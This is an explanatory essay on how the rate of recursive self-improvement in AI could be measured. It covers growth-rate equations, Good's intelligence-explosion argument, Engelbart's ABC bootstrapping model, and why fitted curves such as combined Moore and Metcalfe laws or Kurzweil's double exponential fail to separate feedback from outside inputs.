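# Measuring the rate of recursive self-improvement

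## What the rate of recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which gains in capability make the work that produces further gains more productive. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a company trains a model, its engineers use the model to write code and run experiments, and that work yields a better model, which gives more help with the next one. People may do most of the work or almost none of it. The idea also applies outside AI. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart wanted organisations to get better at improving themselves as well as at their ordinary work.

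Few people dispute that AI companies now have such a loop. How fast it speeds up, and whether it would keep speeding up by itself, are harder to establish, partly because the terms are imprecise.

### Level, growth rate and acceleration

A system's level of capability is how capable it is on a given date. A growth rate is the proportional change in a quantity per unit of time, and acceleration is a rise in the growth rate, whatever the cause. If a quantity measures 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years, its level rises every year but its growth rate falls from 100 per cent to 50 to 33. If the readings are 1, 2, 4 and 8, the growth rate stays at 100 per cent, so growth is exponential but not accelerating, even though the curve gets steeper. If they are 1, 2, 6 and 24, growth accelerates, because the growth rate rises from 100 per cent to 200 to 300.

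Published figures on AI freely mix levels, growth rates and accelerations. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by the time a person would need, used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. The same page credits Claude Opus 4.6 with 12-hour tasks. The 12 hours are a level, and doubling every four months is a growth rate of about eightfold a year. The change from doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year, to doubling every four is an acceleration, but these figures don't identify its cause.

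### Good's argument

The classic argument for expecting runaway self-improvement comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

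Yudkowsky (2013) observed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have questioned Good's "unquestionably". Good's argument establishes that each machine could build a better one, but not how much better. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis: within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If design instead gets harder with each step, the machines may keep improving by ever smaller proportions, and no explosion follows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give this reason for doubting Good's conclusion in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They add that the loop may run into a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, which cleverer machines cannot make up for.

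### What people mean by the term

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later than Good, and people disagree about what it means. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham sorted the current meanings in a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. They found that all of the meanings involve some feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and writers on the forum LessWrong use the term for any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reserves it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for full automation, in which an AI system is "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

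Whether recursive self-improvement is already happening can depend entirely on how it is defined. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted a line from Anthropic's research agenda about signs of AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and interpreted it as recursive self-improvement. By that definition, it was already happening. A month later, when the facts had hardly changed, Favaro and Clark applied their stricter definition and wrote, "We are not there yet." *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that Clark soon distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the laboratories compounds.

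Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) sets three conditions for recursive self-improvement: the loop is closed, each round brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop loses no efficiency as it runs. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but he argues that the conditions won't hold, because automated research does best on single narrow targets, thousands of similar agents working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and people still decide who gets the chips. He expects a trend "more linear than exponential". Someone who uses the term more loosely could accept all of his observations and still say that recursive self-improvement is under way.

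*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 technical papers and concluded that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" conflate very different ambitions, from having a model revise its own answers to having one conduct AI research.

The broad sense is the most useful for measurement because it leaves speed and automation as open questions. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses this sense, and includes cases where people do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon die out. Automation and acceleration can also occur without each other. A laboratory run entirely by AI would slow down if good ideas became scarce faster than its AI researchers improved, while one staffed by people could accelerate if every new model raised their productivity enough.

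### One equation, three kinds of growth

A single equation makes "by enough" precise:

dA/dt = kA^φ

A is the stock of know-how. One proxy for it is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so on that measure A rose 700-fold. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the know-how added per year. The constant k sets the pace and stands for everything the loop does not produce, such as the number of researchers and chips, which are held fixed for now. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing know-how helps or hinders the search for more. Better tools, and in AI better artificial workers, raise φ, while running out of easy discoveries lowers it.

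Economists call a quantity like φ an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. Here the output is new know-how per year and the input is the existing stock of know-how. A one per cent larger stock increases new know-how per year by about half a per cent if φ = 0.5, and by about one and a half per cent if φ = 1.5.

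Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, kA^(φ−1). As A rises, the growth rate falls if φ is below 1, stays at k if φ equals 1, and rises if φ is above 1. The table starts with A = 1 and uses k = 0.693 a year so that A doubles once a year in the exponential case (φ = 1).

| φ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Growth rate when A reaches 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
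| 0.5 | 1.20 years | 1.69 years | 2.39 years | 0.25 a year |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 0.69 a year |
| 1.5 | 0.85 years | 0.60 years | 0.42 years | 1.96 a year |

The row for φ = 0.5 is a numerical reply to Good. Feedback is positive, since know-how helps produce more know-how, and A grows without limit. But each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before it, so proportional growth slows. It slows more sharply in Lambert's straight line, where φ = 0 and the stock of know-how does not affect the yearly gain.

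Values of φ close to 1 are hard to measure. At φ = 1.05, each doubling takes about 3.4 per cent less time than the last. After ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, the doubling time would have shortened by little more than a quarter. Real data are noisy, and φ may change over that time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which a loop accelerates for a while and then stalls on some part of the work that AI does not help with.

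### Why the infinity is not a forecast

In the row for φ = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. The durations (0.85 years, 0.60, 0.42 and so on) add up to 2.9 years, so A doubles infinitely many times within 2.9 years and becomes infinite at the end of them. A becomes infinite in a finite time for every φ above 1. If A starts at 1, that time is 1/(k(φ−1)).

No research programme could follow the curve to that point. After twenty doublings, when A has grown a millionfold, the equation requires the next doubling to take about seven hours. Researchers, human or AI, would have to find improvements, test them and train a new system in that time, and then do it again faster. The equation has no term for the time that a round of research takes, or for resources that run out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field believes in a literal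 infinity. It treats the date as a limit on the model, because something that the equation omits must take over before then. The curve may still describe a long stretch of the growth quite well.

Growth can also keep accelerating without reaching infinity in finite time. If dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without bound, but A is finite on every date. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones call this a "Type I" explosion, and call growth that reaches infinity in finite time "Type II".

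In 1960, *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, announced that the human population would "approach infinity" on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. They had fitted an equation of the same form as the one above, with an exponent of about 2, to 24 historical estimates (Willms, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*). The forecast did rather well for three decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the departure from the curve to about 1993 and links it partly to falling birth rates. The economist Javier Birchenall, cited in the Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* (2026), finds no fault with the mathematics. The mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law. The good fit was evidence about the past exponent but did not ensure that the exponent would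 last.

### Growth from inside and outside the loop

So far k has stood still. In practice companies hire people and buy chips, and both are outside inputs: things that go into research and that the loop does not itself produce. They can make a weak loop look like a strong one. Take φ = 0.5 again, where growth ought to slow, and suppose that hiring and purchasing double k every year. The first three doublings of A now take 0.87, 0.71 and 0.63 years. An observer who recorded only A would report an acceleration, and on the first doubling could barely distinguish it from the case φ = 1.5, which took 0.85. Freeze the outside inputs at the moment A reaches 8, and the next two doublings take 0.73 and then 1.03 years. The speed-up had come from the spending. (It would not have lasted even with the spending, since under these assumptions the doubling time levels off at half a year.)

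Acceleration is self-sustaining if it continues while all outside inputs stay fixed. In the simple equation, this happens when φ is above 1. When know-how affects research through several routes at once, their combined elasticity, rather than any single exponent, must exceed 1.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile helps explain the "self-sustaining" part of "self-sustaining acceleration." In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi had his team draw a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, a few inches at a time. After each early pull, the neutron level rose and then settled. After the last one, it kept rising with nobody touching the rod, because each neutron now gave rise, on average, to slightly more than one other. The level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. This growth was exponential, with a constant doubling time, so the comparison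 does not illustrate self-sustaining acceleration, which would require the doubling time to shorten.

Which inputs count as outside the loop depends on how widely the loop is drawn. If better models earn revenue and the revenue buys chips, a wide enough loop includes the chips. Cunningham and colleagues model that case separately, and they expect these economic loops to turn more slowly than the one that runs through algorithms alone. For the narrower loop, purchased computing power is an outside input even if AI revenue paid for it. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect put the growth in AI chips at about 3.3-fold a year, and the growth in staff at the leading laboratories at two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A shorter doubling time over such a period could come from the hiring, the chips, a stronger loop or some mixture of them. The measurer therefore has to estimate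 whether progress would still speed up if nobody added people, chips or money, a situation that the record does not contain.

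## The Bootstrap Alliance's criteria for a measure

Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, divided an organisation's work into levels that an observer could, at least in principle, watch separately. He did this long before AI companies had a self-improvement loop to measure. The mouse was part of a larger plan to help groups of people solve difficult problems, and the plan depended on getting better at improving.

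### A, B and C activities

Engelbart called an organisation's main work its A activity. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* gives examples ranging from building mousetraps to writing legislation. B activity is any effort to do A better, such as new tools, incentive schemes or a quality programme. C activity is any effort to do B better, such as finding better ways to choose what to improve, introduce changes and learn from them. The Institute thinks most organisations already do some of all three, but their C activity is weak and haphazard.

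The case for C is partly financial. In his keynote address *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, Engelbart (2002) argued that a dollar spent on B can earn more than a dollar spent on A, but that the returns to B eventually fall. Spending on C makes B more productive, which in turn makes A more productive, so the gain multiplies twice. Engelbart called this "a kind of compound return on investment". It is not strictly compounding, because the gains stay in A instead of being reinvested, as interest is in a savings account. Engelbart's remedy was bootstrapping, which the Doug Engelbart Institute's *About an Accelerative Bootstrapping Strategy* defines as feeding gains in a group's problem-solving ability back into the work of improving that ability.

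The Institute illustrates the model with two imaginary organisations, each carrying out the same ambitious plan to help a product team work better together. The product team's work is the A activity, and the people introducing the change are doing B. One organisation runs the change as an ordinary project, while the other has a funded and active C team that helps design the process and brings in ideas from similar teams elsewhere. Both complete the change, but the organisation with the C team finishes faster and is better equipped for the next one. Over time, it takes on more changes, and more ambitious ones, and finishes each in less time, while the other organisation continues to improve step by step.

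The example has no numbers, and a single project could not supply the right ones, because a C team brings in budget and staff from outside and most projects go faster with extra help. The evidence would have to come from a series of changes of similar difficulty. If every change used to take twelve months and now takes ten, the C team has given the organisation a one-off improvement. If successive changes take ten months, then eight, then six and a half, on the same C budget, the organisation is getting better at improving.

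### What the Alliance asked of a measure

Engelbart never published a measure of any of this. He used the term collective IQ for a group's ability to understand complex and urgent problems, choose a solution, carry it out and adjust when something goes wrong. *The Engelbart Hypothesis*, Landau and Clegg's book of conversations with him, records that he would gauge a company's collective IQ by how sensitive it was to opportunities and threats, how quickly it made a plan, and how rapidly it could change the plan and move resources. He thought there was "some measure in there", but he did not explain how to turn these qualities into a number, and the book still lists "How can we measure the collective IQ?" among his questions.

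The criteria also draw on two of Engelbart's other ideas. The first is CoDIAK, a term he coined for the concurrent development, integration and application of knowledge. Several teams pursue different routes to the same goal, keep exchanging what they learn, and apply it to their own work immediately. The second is the dynamic knowledge repository where they store the results. It is a shared, constantly revised collection of discussions, outside information and lessons learned, which everyone involved can read, add to and link together. Engelbart suggested that the repository could itself be a gauge of how well a group understood its problem.

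The Bootstrap Alliance was the body through which he hoped organisations would collaborate on such work. According to the Bootstrap Institute, which ran the scheme, a year's charter subscription cost $30,000 per organisation, and the members first met on 20 and 21 March 1997. In the same year the Alliance considered what a measure of bootstrapping would need. The source for this is a paper by Nick Ragouzis, *Positioning the Bootstrap Alliance*. There were four criteria. A measure would have to:

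- account for the results of A, B and C activities, including their feedback on one another;
- reflect gains in collective IQ;
- measure improvement in a group's ability to develop, integrate and apply knowledge concurrently, using a shared repository;
- capture the amplification that comes from bootstrapping itself.

The Alliance considered five candidate formulas. The first would have registered a rise in collective IQ, but it made a group's efficiency at developing and using knowledge depend only on B acting on A. It had no place for C, so any benefit from C would either go missing or look like a benefit from B. The second candidate expressed a faster rate of performance, as a simple exponential might, and it too left out most of what happens at the separate levels. (The same reasoning rules out combining Moore's law, about transistors on a chip, with Metcalfe's law, about the value of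 networks.)

The other three candidates were more complicated power functions that combined performance at A, B and C in different ways. In all three, the gains depended on applying B and C recursively, so that improvement could act on the means of improvement. The story as passed down includes no choice among the three, no units for any of the levels, and no data.

The demand to account for C separately is sensible, because a measure without it would credit the wrong activity. The demand to "capture" amplification is riskier, because a measure can test whether bootstrapping works only if it could also show that bootstrapping fails. If the formula multiplies the levels together, more C activity will raise the score whether or not it helped anyone. The Alliance was selling subscriptions to a programme of C activity, so it had some interest in a measure that gave C credit.

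### "Engelbart's law"

Most people who come across the 1997 criteria probably find them in an online encyclopaedia entry on "Engelbart's law", which is a weak source. Its editors have marked it as too technical for most readers, asked for further explanation of the sentence that states the law, and flagged missing citations and attributions. Readers would need to check the candidate formulas against Ragouzis's paper before relying on them. The reasons for rejecting the first two formulas are safer to rely on, since a reader can judge them without the algebra.

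The law also exists in two conflicting versions. The encyclopaedia entry presents it as an observation that human performance by its nature improves exponentially, in any field and by any measure. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Engelbart's Law* instead sets out a seven-step prediction. Digital technology would become smaller and cheaper, spread through society at an accelerating rate, and create problems faster than organisations could deal with them. Organisations would therefore have to become "exponentially more intelligent and agile". In this version, exponential improvement is a target that Engelbart feared organisations would miss.

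As an observation, the law cannot be right in its full generality, because no process can be exponential on every measure. When a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, for example, the number of doublings, which is also a measure of the same chips, rises by one every two years. The evidence offered for the law includes a chart by Stephen Jay Kline of the growth of human powers over 100,000 years, with logarithmic scales on both axes. An exponential is not a straight line on such a chart, so a steady upward slope would not be evidence of one. The entry also dismisses "simple compound rates" as far below human ability, which seems to conflict with its support for exponential growth, since that is growth at a compound rate.

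The objection to the two rejected candidates doesn't depend on the law, so these faults don't weaken it. But they do leave the Alliance's positive claim with little support. Even a formula that includes all three levels may not capture the improvement of improvement, as simple arithmetic suggests.

### Three levels, linked in different ways

The following calculations are illustrative and do not reconstruct the Alliance's formulas. Suppose first that the levels add, so that B grows continuously by C per period and A grows continuously by B per period. All three start at 1, and C stays at 1. After t periods, B is 1 + t and A is 1 + t + t²/2. The last column of the table shows the results if C instead keeps pace with A.

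| Periods | A, with C fixed | Growth rate of A, with C fixed | A, with C always equal to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.60 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 0.47 | 20 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.38 | 55 |

With C fixed, A gains more in each period than in the one before, much as the Institute's example suggests. But A's growth is only quadratic, and its growth rate falls by more than half in four periods. Adding a fourth level that improves C in the same way would bring A to 24 after four periods instead of 13, but the growth rate would still fall. Growth would never become exponential, however many such levels an organisation added.

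Linking C to A makes more difference than adding another level would. An organisation might do this by spending a constant share of its output on C. This creates a three-level feedback loop, but the growth rate stays constant at 1.00 per period, so A grows exponentially and reaches 55.

Suppose B is the growth rate of A, starting at 10 per cent a year. If B stays constant, A grows 2.7-fold in ten years. If a fixed amount of C work raises B at a continuous rate of 20 per cent a year, A grows 24-fold in the same time, and its growth rate climbs from 10 to 74 per cent. In a third case, A helps C, so the yearly addition to B is proportional to A. We can set this addition at 0.02 times A so that B again starts out growing at 20 per cent a year.

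| How C affects B | A after 5 years | A after 10 years | A after 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect: B stays at 10 per cent | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| C is fixed and raises B by 20 per cent a year | 2.4 | 24 | 150 |
| C's yearly addition to B grows with A | 2.3 | 23 | about 12,000 |

For ten years the two accelerating cases are nearly the same, with the one without help from A slightly ahead. Two years later they differ by a factor of about 80. Soon after, the case with help from A reaches infinity, which marks the point where the model no longer applies.

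When C is fixed, data on A also cannot show whether A's growth is accelerating because of C or because of A itself. In this case, the growth rate of A always equals 0.1 plus 0.2 times the natural logarithm of A. An organisation with no C activity could follow exactly the same path if its existing know-how raised its growth rate by that formula, which would be a "Type I" explosion, the kind that never reaches infinity. The record of A would be identical in both organisations, even though the acceleration comes from A's effect on itself in one and from a C team that does not depend on A in the other.

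The arithmetic therefore supports the Alliance's first criterion more than it does the Alliance's formulas. The same three levels can produce slowing growth, steady exponential growth or an explosion, depending on how strongly each level acts on the next and whether A feeds back into C. Measuring this requires separate records of B and C, such as how much effort went into improvement and how long each improvement took.

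### The links in practice

Engelbart's laboratory at SRI, a research institute in California, tried to make the return link as strong as possible. He told Landau and Clegg that everyone in his group had used the system they were building for almost all of their work. In 1968 the laboratory demonstrated the mouse, hypertext links, multiple windows and live video calls with shared screens at a conference. The economist Robin Hanson later compared Engelbart's plan with that of "UberTool", an imaginary firm that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can more or less take over the world. Hanson's *Friendly Teams* presents Engelbart's group as a real case with much of what such a firm would need: a skilled team, an early grasp of what computers could do, and a plan for tools that improve one another.

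No such burst followed. Yudkowsky argued in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* (2008) that the mouse made people more productive but did little to help them produce further gains in productivity. In Engelbart's terms, it helped with A but had only a weak effect on the levels above it. This explanation fits the arithmetic well, but it is still a historical judgement made with the outcome known, since there are no figures for how much the laboratory's earlier tools sped up the development of its later ones.

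In a smaller case, Darla Hewett, who contributed a chapter to the book by Landau and Clegg, helped a small manufacturer replace a rigid software system with one that its employees could redesign themselves. Staff changed the customer forms, the ordering process and the models of the factory floor as they found better ways to work. Hewett reports that the company rose from 31st to 3rd in sales within a couple of years, with the same number of people. Because the staff did not grow, the most obvious outside input was roughly fixed, unlike in most success stories.

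However, the account is Hewett's own and has no comparison company, and a firm's sales rank depends on its competitors as well as on the firm. The rank is also a level A result, which Hewett attributes to a B activity, letting the people who did the work improve it. The C activity would have been a "model of models" covering all the ways the firm improved itself, which was the part she found "tricky". If the company had recorded how long each redesign took and how much it helped, we could see whether later redesigns came faster than earlier ones, which its sales rank can't show.

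## Why exponential curves and combined laws do not measure it

The Bootstrap Alliance objected to combinations of Moore's law and Metcalfe's law, the two best-known growth laws in computing, as well as to simple exponentials. The product of the two laws does not measure recursive self-improvement, for reasons that apply to many other fitted curves, even though it grows very fast and seems a natural way to describe an organisation whose computers and connections both keep improving.

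### The two laws

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip. In the mid-1970s Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted that this number could double every 24 months. Leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is almost exactly a doubling every two years. Many people quote 18 months instead, usually for computing power.

Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, proposed Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows as the square of its number of users. Each of n users can connect to n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) connections, or roughly n². Metcalfe (2013) recalled that the law began as a sales tool for Ethernet in the early 1980s and reached a wider public through the writer George Gilder in the mid-1990s.

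*Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* points out that Moore's law is exponential in time, while Metcalfe's law is quadratic in network size. Because Metcalfe's law does not include time, it gives a growth rate only when combined with a forecast of user numbers.

Metcalfe's law may also have the wrong exponent. Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006) objected in *Metcalfe's law is wrong* that the connections in a network are not all equally valuable. Suppose a network has n members, and each member's most useful contact is worth 1, the next a half, the next a third and so on. Each member's n − 1 contacts are then worth roughly the natural logarithm of n in total, and the whole network is worth about n log n. Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) had already reached the same formula through several quantitative arguments. When a network grows from one million members to two million,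 its value quadruples under Metcalfe's law but grows by a factor of about 2.1 under the n log n formula.

Van Hove (2016) noted that the critics had offered no data from real networks. Zhang, Liu and Xu (2015), in *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law*, used such data to compare four laws and found that Metcalfe's square law fitted both companies best. But Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, found that a cube law fitted better, using figures up to 2020 for Facebook and 2019 for Tencent. For Facebook, the typical error was 2.6 per cent of the range of the data with a cube law, 5.7 per cent with the square law and 14.3 per cent with n log n. The square law was the best fit only for periods ending in 2013 or earlier.

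These tests use a company's annual revenue as the value of its network, which makes the exponent hard to interpret. Facebook earned about $6.40 per monthly user in 2013 and $30.70 in 2020, and some of the increase may have come from better advertising tools or new products. In 2019 Tencent's revenue rose from $45 billion to $54 billion although its user numbers fell slightly, and a fourth-power law became the best fit. A network effect can't explain the rise in revenue, since the network had shrunk. Van Hove warned in *Metcalfe's Law and Network Quality* (2016) that a network's value may depend on more than its size. Zhang and Xu report that Van Hove's own tests, which allowed for changes in quality, favoured the square law over its older rivals even more clearly. The evidence is therefore against n log n, at least for these two companies, but it doesn't establish any particular power.

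### Multiplying them

Suppose that chips double every 18 months and users every two years. If a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users, its growth rate is twice that of users, so it doubles every year. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. Chips contribute two-thirds of a doubling a year and the network contributes one, so their product doubles every 0.6 years, or about seven months.

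The combined curve grows much faster than either law alone, but its hundredth doubling takes 0.6 years, just like the first. It is another exponential, so its growth rate never rises. The dispute over Metcalfe's exponent affects only the speed. A cube law gives a faster exponential. With n log n, the growth rate falls, though too slowly to notice, because the logarithm adds less and less.

Raising one law to the power of the other has a different effect. In the last two rows of the table, chips and network value both start at 1, and network value is the exponent.

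| Combination | Doublings per year at the start | Doublings per year after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips × n² | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Chips × n³ | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Chips × n log n, starting from a million users | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Chips to the power of n² | 0.67 | 16.4 |
| Chips to the power of n², with no new users after the first year | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The fourth row accelerates dramatically, but only because we assumed that the number of users would keep doubling. Once users stop arriving, the exponent stops rising and the curve becomes an ordinary exponential again. Real user numbers do level off. Zhang and Xu found that an S-shaped curve fitted the growth of both networks well, and between 2013 and 2020 Facebook's users were doubling only about every six years. (If chips are the exponent instead, the acceleration comes from the assumed chip schedule.)

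The power formula also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If we count the network's starting value as 1,000 instead of 1, the growth rate becomes a thousand times higher, although nothing about the chips or the users has changed. If the formula multiplied its terms instead, the same choice would only multiply the whole curve by a constant.

A combination of the two laws can produce an accelerating curve, but it has three faults as a measure of self-improvement: it uses time in place of the causes of progress, has no term for improvements to the improver, and holds its exponents constant.

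### Time in place of causes

Moore's law predicts transistor counts from the year alone, without accounting for what engineers do. This is convenient for forecasting, but very different processes can produce the same curve. The roboticist Hans Moravec modeled some of them in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), where W is the world's knowledge and V is the speed of its computers.

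In one version, a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, without help from computers, and each addition multiplies computer speed by the same factor. Computer speed then grows exponentially without any feedback. In another version, computers produce the knowledge, and their speed is proportional to how much knowledge there is. Faster computers add knowledge faster, which makes computers faster still, so speed again grows exponentially, this time entirely because of feedback. Data on speed alone could not distinguish the two versions.

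The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated the research effort behind Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided semiconductor firms' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, and found that each doubling of chip density now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their estimate of research productivity, the proportional improvement per researcher, fell by about 7 per cent a year over that period.

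Transistor counts kept doubling every two years because research effort grew about as fast as research productivity fell. If output is proportional to effort, a research force of the original size would now need some 36 years for one doubling. The spending records show that much of the steady growth came from adding researchers, which is an outside input. Someone who looked only at transistor counts could miss this and conclude that chip research was as productive as ever, or that better chips were sustaining the growth by helping to design their successors. Better computers may still have helped, since research might have become even harder without them.

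### Changing the engineers' computers

None of these formulas has a term for the ability of the people or machines doing the improving, so we can't use them to calculate how better tools would change the pace of research.

Yudkowsky ran into this problem in a 2008 debate over the claim that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) compares this argument to the reasoning of a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single $10,000 bond. The bond pays him $500 a year, so he has used his earnings to raise his earning power. But he spends the $500, so his total earnings still grow in a straight line, only slightly more steeply. They would compound if he kept reinvesting the interest.

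Yudkowsky proposed testing whether a loop is like the single bond or like compound interest by changing the stock that supposedly drives it and watching the effect on the rate. He imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from 1998, ten years out of date, or computers from 2018, sealed so that the engineers got the speed without learning how the machines worked. If better computers were the main reason for progress in chips, the first change would cripple Moore's law and the second would speed it up enormously. He guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to 19 in the first case and to 17 in the second.

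His guesses imply an elasticity of about 0.012. Computers that double in speed every 18 months become about 100 times faster in ten years. If a hundredfold change in speed alters the doubling time by only a month, then making computers 1 per cent faster makes research about 0.012 per cent faster. With everything else constant, this would shorten each successive doubling by less than 1 per cent.

He contrasted this with a scenario he did not consider realistic, in which the researchers are software running on the chips they design. Chips 64 times faster would make them do research 64 times faster, so the elasticity is 1. If the first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes nine, the one after that four and a half, and the equation reaches infinity after three years. We cannot tell from human history whether Moore's law is exponential in calendar time or in researchers' thinking time, because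 human brains have run at the same speed throughout. We could distinguish the two hypotheses only if the researchers changed.

The estimate for Intel is weak. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he did not work there. One commenter replied that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines and hardly notice the cost, but he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real difficulty. Another commenter thought the bottleneck was getting smaller circuits to work reliably, which supports the low guess. Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote about Engelbart's group, objected more generally that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without producing accelerating growth, so showing that a loop exists does not settle how growth will behave.

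The method is better than the guess because it deliberately changes one input while holding the others fixed, as the definition of an elasticity requires. A company usually gets newer computers along with newer knowledge, more staff and a larger budget, and the sealed boxes are meant to keep these inputs separate.

Moravec showed that the past may reveal little when the improver is about to change. In the version he called most realistic, people work at a steady pace while computers gradually add a contribution proportional to their speed. The table uses his equation and assumes a Moore's law doubling time of 18 months when people do all the work.

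| Computers' contribution to research, compared with people's | Current doubling time | Time until the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 17.8 months | 10 years |
| 10 per cent | 16.4 months | 5.2 years |
| 100 per cent | 9 months | 1.5 years |

Ten years before this equation reaches infinity, the doubling time has fallen by less than a week, too little to notice in real data. An exponential fitted at that point would match the record extremely well but predict later growth badly. Moravec called the equation's assumption that every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. When he weakened the assumption somewhat, the equation still reached infinity, but when he made speed merely proportional to knowledge, growth became exponential. The future of the loop therefore depends on how knowledge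 affects speed, which cannot be determined from the fitted exponential.

### Exponents that change

Even a formula with feedback in it can mislead if its exponent is constant, as in the simple growth equation dA/dt = kA^φ. Suppose φ is 1.5 while know-how (A) grows from 1 to 10, and 0.5 while it grows from 10 to 100. The proportional growth rate more than triples in the first stretch, then falls back to its starting value. Fitting one exponent to readings taken at equal proportional steps gives φ = 1, the value for steady exponential growth. In fact, the feedback loop was strong enough to accelerate growth by itself in the first stretch and too weak to maintain the growth rate in the second.

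A loop could quite plausibly weaken in AI research, where Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that later stall. It could also get stronger, for example if AI systems began to choose good experiments as well as run them. A fixed exponent averages over both kinds of change.

Von Foerster's population curve had the same weakness, although it was not an exponential. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) describes the feedback that people usually read into it: a larger population produces more technology, which supports a still larger population. But the curve had no separate terms for technology or birth rates, so it could not show that this feedback later weakened.

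The best-fitting exponent in Metcalfe's law also changed with the period of the data, from 2 to 3 for Facebook and from 2 to 3 and then 4 for Tencent. The increase could mean that users had become more valuable to one another, which a fixed exponent of 2 would miss, or that the companies had learned to earn more from each user, which a rising exponent would wrongly attribute to the network. Letting the exponent vary therefore solves the problem only if other data show why it changed.

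### Kurzweil's double exponential

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known attempt to go beyond a simple exponential in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. On a scale where an exponential appears as a straight line, the points curved upwards. He reported that speed per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

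The acceleration he found was gradual. The formula he fitted to the data gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. The growth rate therefore took about 57 years to double.

Kurzweil explained the curve with equations much like Moravec's, set out most clearly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Computer power is proportional to knowledge, and the growth of knowledge is proportional to computer power:

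V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give a plain exponential. The feedback is there, but it only keeps the growth rate constant, so it cannot explain the upward bend in his data. To get the bend, Kurzweil added the resources that people devote to computation, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises with time. All of the acceleration comes from N. If spending stops growing, the growth rate stops rising and knowledge grows as an ordinary exponential again. By the definitions used here, an outside input drives this acceleration, and it is not self-sustaining.

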